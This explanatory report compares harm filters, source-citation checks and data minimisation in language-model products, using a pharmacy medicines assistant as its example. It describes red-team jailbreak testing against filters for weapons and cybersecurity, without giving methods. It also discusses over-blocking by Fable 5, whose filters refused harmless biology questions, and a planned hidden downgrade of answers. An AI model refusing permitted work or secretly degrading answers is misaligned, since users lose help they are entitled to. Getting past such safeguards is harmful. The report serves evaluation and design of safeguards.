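# Harm filters, source citations and data minimisation as separate safety layers in language model products

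## What harm filters, citation checks and data limits each judge

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and customer-service assistants, and such products can go wrong in at least three ways. They can give harmful answers, such as working instructions for a weapon. They can give false answers. They can also use, expose or store personal data that they did not need for the job.

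An output-harm filter is a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that checks generated text against a written content policy and can block, replace or flag the text. Citation grounding links the claims in an answer to identified source passages. Data minimisation limits a product to the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Each of these safeguards is a separate layer because it judges one property of a request, an answer or a record, and can act on it without relying on the others.

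Vendors often sell several layers as a bundle. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a product from Amazon's cloud business, describes a single "guardrail" that combines content filters, banned topics and filters for sensitive information. Bundling is convenient for the buyer, but it makes it easy to call an answer simply safe or unsafe, when the answer can pass any one of the layers and fail the other two.

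### From the message to the log

Two companies usually stand behind a product. The provider runs the model, and the deployer builds something on top of it. Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, follows a request from the user's input through the interface and the model to the log and the returned answer. With a document search added, the path looks like this:

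1. The user types a message into the deployer's website or app. A filter can refuse a dangerous request at this point. Redaction, which means finding personal data in text and removing it or putting a placeholder in its place, can strip out a name before the message travels any further.
2. The product may then perform retrieval: it fetches documents or web pages and places them in the model's input. This step settles which sources the answer can cite. The deployer can screen out harmful or untrustworthy documents, and can keep customer records out of the search altogether.
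3. The provider's model generates an answer from the message, the documents and the deployer's standing instructions.
4. Checks run on the answer before the user sees it. A harm filter compares it with the policy, a groundedness check tests automatically whether it follows from the source text supplied with it, and redaction can mask personal details.
5. The provider, the deployer or both may store the message and the answer. Here the work falls almost entirely to the data layer.

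Real products follow this order fairly closely. If a message fails the input check in AWS's system, the user gets a preset refusal and the system discards the model's work. Otherwise the system checks the answer, then replaces it, masks parts of it or passes it on unchanged. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* places personal data masking before the model, document filtering at retrieval, and response filtering, fact checking and sensitive data removal after the model. A groundedness check has to come after the model because it needs an answer to test. Data minimisation can act at every step, including logging, which is easy to overlook. Blocked content can still appear in the log as plain text unless the customer switches that logging off, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*, so an answer that no user saw may be stored for months.

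These checks are separate from training a model to behave. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists the usual training methods: learning from people's preferences between answers, imitating examples of harmless behaviour, and removing harmful material from the training data. These methods change what the model tends to produce, whereas a run-time check is a separate program that inspects a particular answer and can stop it.

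### What each layer compares with what

A harm filter judges a text only against its own policy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran three public harm classifiers over the same answers from five small open models. On questions about fraud and scams, Meta's LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of the answers, the Allen Institute's WildGuard 16.2%, and Google's ShieldGemma 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud does not clearly fall under any of them, so the low rate does not mean the classifier is broken. Across all subjects, agreement between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

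Under any policy, the text of one answer is sometimes not enough to judge risk. OpenAI has noted that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

Citation grounding checks text against a set of sources instead of a policy. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test in which a statement s passes if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. In one example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage doesn't give his age, because the listener can work it out from the dates. The test applies to what a sentence means in its conversation,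 so "He was 25 years old" can be compared with a source only after the preceding question has established who he was and when he was that age. This dependence on context matters a good deal for medical answers.

Data minimisation tests personal data against the purpose it is held for. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considers data adequate if there is enough of it for the purpose, relevant if it has a rational link to the purpose, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation holds no more than the purpose requires. Holding too little data can therefore also be a failure. The European Commission leaves the assessment to the company in charge of the data, and prefers anonymous data wherever that is sufficient. The ICO's *How do the data protection principles help us avoid accidental breaches?* explains that under a companion rule, storage limitation, an organisation may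 keep personal information only for as long as it needs it.

The three layers overlap a little in practice. WildGuard's categories include privacy and misinformation, so a harm policy can cover personal data or false claims. But a filter applying that policy still has only the text to work from, so it can't check a claim against sources or check what the company logged.

### The medicines assistant

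Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a medicines assistant that answers from *Paracetamol for adults*, a page from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). A customer types in her full name, date of birth and diagnosis of decompensated cirrhosis (advanced liver disease), and asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

The page gives a limit of eight ordinary 500mg tablets in 24 hours, or 4 grams. It also warns that paracetamol may not suit people with a liver or kidney condition, and that people under 50kg may need a lower dose, but it gives no figures for either group. Ireland's health service, the HSE, sets a maximum of 1 gram up to twice a day for people with decompensated cirrhosis, which is half the standard limit. For people under 50kg, its maximum is 15mg per kilogram of body weight up to four times a day.

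Getting this wrong can harm patients. HSE describes a 78-year-old nursing home resident, Jennifer, who weighed 34kg and received four 1-gram doses within 24 hours, a standard amount for an adult. Her reading on a blood test of liver health rose from 26 to 3,200 units per litre. She recovered after four days on an antidote and a week in hospital.

The question depends on the customer's diagnosis, which halves the limit, but not on her name. Her age might matter, but her full date of birth isn't needed. The assistant should also have her weight, which she hasn't given. HSE counted 248 reported incidents with paracetamol in patients under 50kg between 2021 and 2025, and one recurring theme was staff prescribing it with no weight on record.

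The table lists every combination of verdicts. "Harmful" means the answer breaks a policy against advice that could injure the person asking. "Supported" means the NHS page backs the answer. "Excess data" means the product used, showed or kept more personal data than the question required. The entries record what a perfect judge would find, which is more than any actual filter would catch.

| Harmful? | Supported? | Excess data? | Case |
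|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | The answer passes on the NHS warning about liver conditions and sends her to the pharmacist. The product removed her name and date of birth at the start. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same answer, but the log keeps her name and date of birth next to the diagnosis. |
| No | No | No | "You must take the tablets with food." Harmless, private and false: the NHS page allows them with or without food. |
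| No | No | Yes | The same false rule about food, in a reply that repeats her full name and date of birth. |
| Yes | Yes | No | "The limit for adults is eight 500mg tablets in 24 hours", with a link to the NHS page. True, cited and dangerous for her. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The eight-tablet answer again, after the product copied her entire customer account into the model's input. |
| Yes | No | No | "You can take up to twelve tablets a day", with a link to the same page, which gives eight. |
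| Yes | No | Yes | The twelve-tablet answer, and the chain saves her diagnosis so that it can aim advertising at her. |

Whether the true, cited and dangerous answer passes a citation check depends on its wording. Stated as a general rule about adults, the eight-tablet limit passes the "According to P, s" test. Reworded as "You can take eight tablets", it means in this conversation that a woman with advanced liver disease can take eight tablets. The NHS page does not support that claim, so a strict judge would fail it. Many checks are less strict. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of automatic detectors, includes a typical set of instructions, which has the detector pass an answer that is incomplete for the question as long as the source supports everything in it. The general rule would easily pass such a check, but it is dangerous because it leaves out a warning further down the same NHS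 page.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) argues that labelling sentences only as supported or unsupported misses those that repeat a claim from the source but drop a critical qualifier, so it grades each citing sentence on five levels. This is an improvement, but a citation check is still not a harm filter, because a faithful summary of a page can also hurt someone.

### Good sources and harmful answers

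The layers can work against each other, since a model may give more harmful answers when it works from reputable documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered from its own knowledge and then from five paragraphs of English Wikipedia. Most of the models were markedly less safe when given the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

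Dangerous material in Wikipedia explains little of the increase. The retrieved paragraphs were harmless in 94.7% of cases, and in those cases Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. One model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers on vehicles into advice on evading pursuit. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise documents is unlike anything in the models' safety training, so their training to refuse does not carry over.

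Indira Saravanan and Fraser agree only in part. When they supplied documents on the right topic that did not contain the answer, most of their five models returned to roughly their usual rate of harmful answers, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the clear exception. But when a retrieved Wikipedia article did contain the answer, every model answered harmful questions more accurately. Ministral-3-8B went from 26.0% correct to 90.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 6.4% to 41.3%. The study measured accuracy and harm separately, and some accurate answers were fairly harmless. But a citation check would also pass the dangerous ones, correctly by its own standard, which makes them a purer example of the case in the table's fifth row.

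Both studies tested models that are small or now old, without filters, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a current commercial product. The two verdicts would still be independent if the percentages were different.

### Supported and true

A citation check tests whether a source supports an answer, and no layer directly tests whether the answer is true. Rashkin and colleagues declined to judge whether statements are factual, and left the quality of the source to a separate assessment. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between support and truth for questions about geography, where a model can ignore the document it was given and still answer correctly.

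*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a model to score each sentence of an answer for faithfulness to the source and for correctness. A sentence can be "faithful but incorrect" if the source is wrong or out of date, or "unfaithful but correct" if it relies on general knowledge that the source does not contain.

A correct statement can fail a groundedness check. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that, with her condition, the paracetamol limit is 2 grams a day. That is correct according to HSE's guidance, but the figure is not on the NHS page. If the product retrieved only that page, a strict groundedness check would flag the figure as ungrounded. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* counts any new information in a response as ungrounded. The check would then block the most useful answer in the example.

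Official sources can also disagree. Frimley ICB (2025), a local NHS body in England, allows up to 3 grams a day for people weighing 41 to 49kg. HSE's rule of 15mg per kilogram, four times a day, gives 2.7 grams for someone who weighs 45kg. An answer that cites either body passes a citation check, although at most one of the two figures is the right maximum. The difference is small and probably wouldn't worry a pharmacist, but checking answers against sources can't resolve it.

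### How often a check gets it wrong

Checks make mistakes in practice, and four numbers help describe them. Recall is the share of real cases that a check catches, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't catch. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable answers that the check wrongly stops. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is how common real cases are.

Recall and the false-block rate belong to the check itself. Precision depends on the base rate as well, and this regularly catches people out:

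precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-block rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of a harm check's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common real cases are. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A check with 90% recall that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary messages would catch 450 of those 500. It would also flag 9,995 of the 999,500 ordinary messages, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. If one message in ten were a real case, 91% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

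A deployer can usually raise the threshold for a flag, which reduces false blocks but lets more real cases through. Where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For the pharmacy chain, a false block means a customer has to ring the shop, while a miss could lead to another case like Jennifer's.

Base rates matter just as much for reading test scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in a common category of harm does far more damage than the same rate in a rare one. It proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations. Pharmacy customers, for example, often ask about doses but hardly ever about explosives. If 2,000 customers ask about doses each day and 1% get a dangerous answer, 20 people a day are affected, regardless of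 the assistant's score on weapons.

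## How output filters detect and stop harmful text

A harm filter begins as a written policy, and many of its mistakes come from what that policy covers and how precisely it does so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the policy behind the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. "Prohibited use" includes ransomware and other malware. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes debugging and installing security patches. The filter is meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. It also deliberately blocks a large share of low-risk requests.

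### From policy to action

The traditional way to build a filter is to label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy and train a classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The filter therefore tends to miss kinds of harmful text that the examples don't cover, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

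Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on what the model may help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it may not (such as making the most tightly restricted chemicals). The company automatically generates artificial examples from these rules and trains the classifier on them. It revised Fable 5's biology filter the same way in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the rules to describe the exemptions for harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new examples and retrained the classifier.

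A filter built for one policy may do badly under another. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues ran several existing filters on their own set of harmful and harmless answers. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 52.5% of the harmful ones, although nearly every flag it raised was correct. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 82.7%. The researchers had used both filters to help label part of the data, which if anything should have raised their scores.

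The trained classifier scores each text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, sets several of its thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This fixes the refusal rate in advance, and recall is the share of harmful text that the classifier catches at that rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a company blocks by deliberately setting the threshold low.

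When a filter flags an answer, the product can block it, replace it with a standard message, route the request to a less capable model, or let the answer through and mark it for review. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower checks in the background, so the user gets a quick answer and the company can still step in later. Misuse spread over many requests usually needs this later review, which depends on stored logs.

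### What the filter takes as input

The simplest filter checks only the answer. Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks whether twelve paracetamol tablets a day would be safe, and the assistant replies, "Yes, that's fine." This filter would miss the danger because the reply is harmful only as an answer to that question. Anthropic's older system filtered questions and answers separately, and testers found harmful exchanges in which neither part looked harmful by itself.

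An exchange classifier checks the question first, then checks the answer together with the question, in batches, as the model generates it. Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying testers to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got more than five of the eight answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

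Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair of filters and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But the older system's rate would produce only about four in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be partly luck. The time that successful attacks took is better evidence. Four attacks on the older system got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also used 50% more computing power, because a larger model had to process the answers.

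A probe doesn't process the text separately at all. As a model generates an answer, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form, the probability of harm at position t in the text is

p(t) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

where a(t) is the list of activations at that point, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has computed the activations anyway, so the probe costs next to nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

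Google uses probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones made about as few errors as a full language model used as a filter, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because many designs average over the whole text, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped a good deal, but did little against attackers who adapt to the filter. The study covered only user inputs, not the model's answers.

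A pharmacy chain that rents a model over the internet cannot access its activations, so only the provider can install a probe. Each probe is also built for one model, and a new version of that model may need a new probe.

The remaining design takes a written policy as an input, along with the text to be checked. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download, works this way and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer changes the policy by editing the document, so the pharmacy could add a rule about liver disease and apply it within hours, without labelling any examples.

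The flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode got 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a developer can't rely on that reasoning to explain why a text failed.

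Exceptions to rules are a particular problem. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name exactly which rules each of 1,000 conversations broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented concepts throughout, so that models could not rely on what they already knew.

| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly named | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
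|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This is a stricter standard than most products need, since a filter can block an answer without identifying every rule it breaks. The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is still alarming. Most of the loss disappears when the model gets one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted, which suggests that its main difficulty is combining rules across a long document. Zhang and colleagues also found models reacting to keywords, for example by treating a claim the chatbot quoted or denied as one it endorsed. Other models applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition. A policy on medicine doses is mostly exceptions, so the pharmacy would benefit from splitting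 it up and testing each rule separately.

Filters that reason in text are also slow and use a lot of computing power. *LPG* (2026) measured some of them at more than ten times the running time of faster designs, and OpenAI has spent up to 16% of the total computing power of some recent launches on safety reasoning. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a faster filter, which picks the relevant rules from an editable tree of policies and then classifies the text. Classification takes 58 milliseconds on average and the whole process 240. The filter was 93.7% accurate on the paper's own 7,033 test cases, but those don't show how well it would handle policies like the ones in *SafePyramid*.

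### Judging half an answer

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still generating it, so the user may read something harmful before the filter reacts. Filtering the complete text before displaying it avoids this, but the user has to wait for the whole answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) suggests holding back the first few tokens until the filter has checked them. This adds a short delay and protects only the opening of the answer.

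An ordinary filter does badly on partial answers because it was trained on complete ones. Li and colleagues measured this with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A classifier with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 on complete answers but 78.6 when it had to judge them token by token. It caught nearly all the harmful answers in both cases. The lower score came from false alarms, probably because a filter that judges an answer at every token has hundreds of chances to be wrong.

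The Streaming Content Monitor is a filter trained on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label on every word. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This method is crude because it labels even a harmless verb in a harmful sentence as harmful, but the two subtler methods its developers tried gave worse labels.

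During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the whole answer. A penalty applies when the whole answer scores as harmful but none of its tokens do, which trains the token scorer to account for how the answer is likely to continue. In use, only the token scorer runs alongside the chatbot, and it stops the answer once it has counted k harmful tokens.

The monitor reached a macro F1 above 95 after processing an average of 18% of the tokens, about the same score as a filter given the complete text. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in the data run to about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, which may be a harmless preamble or the first two steps of the instructions. The scores could be somewhat lower on real traffic because the same automatic method labelled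 the test and training answers.

Raising k increases precision from about 84% to 98% but lowers recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues recommend a low k for children's products and a more tolerant setting for customer service. That advice doesn't suit the medicines assistant, because although it is customer service, misses there are far worse than false blocks.

StreamGuard, the filter Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues present in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), is designed to stop an answer before it becomes harmful. It estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. To create the training data, they took unfinished answers to unsafe prompts and had four language models complete each one four times. An existing filter scored all 16 completions, and the average became the target for that unfinished answer. The target is low for an opening such as "The", because most continuations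 are harmless, and high for a sentence that announces bomb-making instructions, even before any instruction has appeared.

On 813 harmful answers, the largest StreamGuard model intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. A leading filter that detects harm only after it appears in the text missed 7.9%. An intervention counted as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user could have read that entire sentence.

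Forecasting can flag an answer because of text the model hasn't written yet, but it added no false blocks on a set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these answers and the detection filter 4.6%. However, any mistakes made by the filter that scored the completions carry over into the training targets.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ and the arithmetic of cascades

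Running a good classifier on every exchange is expensive, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. If the cheap classifier costs c1 per exchange, the expensive one costs c2, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the expensive one, then

average cost = c1 + p × c2

recall = r1 × r2

Here r1 is the share of harmful exchanges that the low-compute classifier passes on to the high-compute one, and r2 is the share of those that the high-compute one catches.

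Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 3, and the first sends 10% of exchanges to the second. The average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 units for running the second classifier on everything. If the first classifier passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. If the first passes on only 80%, the cascade can't catch more than 80%, however accurate the second is. Designers therefore set the first threshold low. The resulting false flags do little harm because they trigger a second check rather than a refusal. If the second classifier receives 10% of harmless exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.5% of those, the cascade blocks only 0.05% of all harmless exchanges.

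These compute requirements are close to those of a cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as its second, which handled about 10% of traffic. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units for the new cascade, about an eighth of the 1.3 units for the old one, and they also report a roughly eightfold saving.

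In the resulting system, Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe scores every exchange while the model is generating. The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may start with a harmless sentence. Training therefore gives most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, and averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Averaging the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

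| System | Computing cost, older filters = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, question and answer separately | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any system in the table. Compared with the older filters, the reduction is about 29-fold, and some of it comes from newer models and better engineering. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first published version of its classifiers in 2025. That version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

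The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, with the system running in the background. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 2025 version's 0.38%. In the table, it is also slightly higher than the rate for the cascade without the probe, though users would hardly notice either rate.

Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail. This is a strong result, but a discovery rate based on one finding is uncertain. The earlier cascade is also a reason for caution, because paid testers found no such jailbreak for it either, and then experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The tests cover only weapons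 of mass destruction. Anthropic has since applied the same two-stage design to cybersecurity in Fable 5, as SC Media (2026) reported at the launch.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe. The system passes exchanges with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, the language model handled about 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide. Multiplying the recall of the two stages no longer gives the recall of the whole system, because the probe can block an exchange without the language model.

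### Most flags are false when harm is rare

When harmful exchanges are very rare, most of the exchanges a filter blocks can be harmless, even if its false-block rate is as low as 0.05%. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a filter with that false-block rate and 95% recall catches 95 of them but also blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. About 595 exchanges are blocked in total, and 95 of those blocks are correct, which is a precision of about 16%.

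For half of its flags to be correct, the filter would need a false-block rate of about 0.0095%, or roughly one mistake in 10,500 harmless exchanges. A rate that low is hard even to measure. Anthropic reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons content caught almost 95% of the harmful conversations in a set of artificial examples and raised no false alarms. But real traffic is a much better test, because a filter with a false-block rate of 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 harmless exchanges on average, would often process several hundred of them without a mistake.

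The right response to a flag depends on this precision. In the example, five out of six flagged users have done nothing wrong, so closing accounts automatically would be unfair and bad for business. Human reviewers could read all 595 flagged exchanges in a few days. Refusing the 500 harmless requests may be justified if it also stops 95 requests about weapons, but not if it only stops 95 rude jokes.

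### Over-blocking in medicine and security

Filters wrongly block doctors, biology students and security staff more often than other users, because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In its first week, asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

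A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions to the model. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology and 8 of 15 in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject give only rough rates, and Anthropic has since retrained the filter. Still, the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, so it was clearly reacting to the subject rather than the danger.

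Such blocks also distort measurements of what the model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%.

The filter allowed security exam questions, but it blocks much of the work that security professionals do. According to Anthropic, penetration testing is part of their daily work, and whether it is a crime depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A more accurate classifier would not fix this, because the text of a request can't prove who sent it or whether they have permission. Checking who the customer is might fix it, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science professionals, with looser filters for people who qualify.

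Outside pressure can also make a filter stricter. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the stricter filter inconvenienced programmers to block a capability that was already widely available.

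Anthropic defends over-blocking on the grounds that a false block annoys someone, while help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. The company says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that a wide safety margin makes jailbreaks less useful, since many of them only unlock harmless requests. Some evidence suggests that the strictness works. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one outside partner tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, along with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

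The argument is reasonable for a launch, but it gets weaker with time. The August revision cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the original blocks did little for safety. Anthropic gives no figures for recall before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

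### Sending the request to a weaker model

Routing makes a false block less disruptive. When a Fable filter flags a request, the Claude apps by default rerun it on an older or less capable model, which has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.2. Flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. No model answers requests that try to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

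Switching to a weaker model when a filter flags a conversation suits dangers that depend on how capable the model is. A weaker model can explain a lab result nearly as well but gives much less help to someone trying to make a weapon. Because a false flag now leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, the company can set a stricter threshold. This doesn't help researchers in virology, toxicology or drug design, who wanted the stronger model for their work. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research.

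Users need to know when a filter has affected an answer. Anthropic originally planned to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. After an outcry, it switched to a visible change of model. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). A hidden downgrade is worse than a refusal in one respect, because the user can't tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake and has no reason to look elsewhere.

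The filters check everything the model receives, including files, search results and stored memory, so a retrieved document can trigger a block even if the customer's message was harmless. Automatic switching is off by default for developers. If the pharmacy chain built its assistant on Fable without setting up a fallback, a flagged question about paracetamol poisoning would return a code indicating that the model had stopped, and the chain's software would determine what the customer saw.

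## How answers are tied to sources and checked against them

A harm filter compares an answer with a policy, so it can't determine whether the pharmacy's source gives a limit of eight tablets or twelve. To check this, the product retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question, splits them into units small enough to cite, and gives them to the model. The model generates an answer, and either the model or a later program attaches the citations. The product then checks whether the cited text supports the answer, and shows, repairs or withholds the answer.

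### Retrieving and splitting

A product can only cite what its search found, and searches miss a lot. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of citation tests that many later studies use. On one of its three question sets, the top five search results contained only 56.8% of the expected answers. The model had to omit the rest or supply them from memory.

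ALCE splits its documents into 100-word passages because readers can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page, and because more passages fit into the model's input. Even smaller units can separate related information. On the NHS page, the eight-tablet limit and the warning about liver conditions are in different places, so a model that cites single sentences can cite the limit precisely but leave out the warning. The pharmacy could reduce this risk by joining the two into one unit before the model receives them.

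### Citing during or after generation

Some systems have the model cite sources as it generates the answer, while others let it finish a draft and then look for passages that match. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches, almost entirely on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The paper scores each answer's citations against a reference list for the question. Coverage is the share of that list that appears in the answer, and correctness is the F1 score of the citations, which combines precision and recall.

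| Test set | During generation: coverage / correctness | Afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

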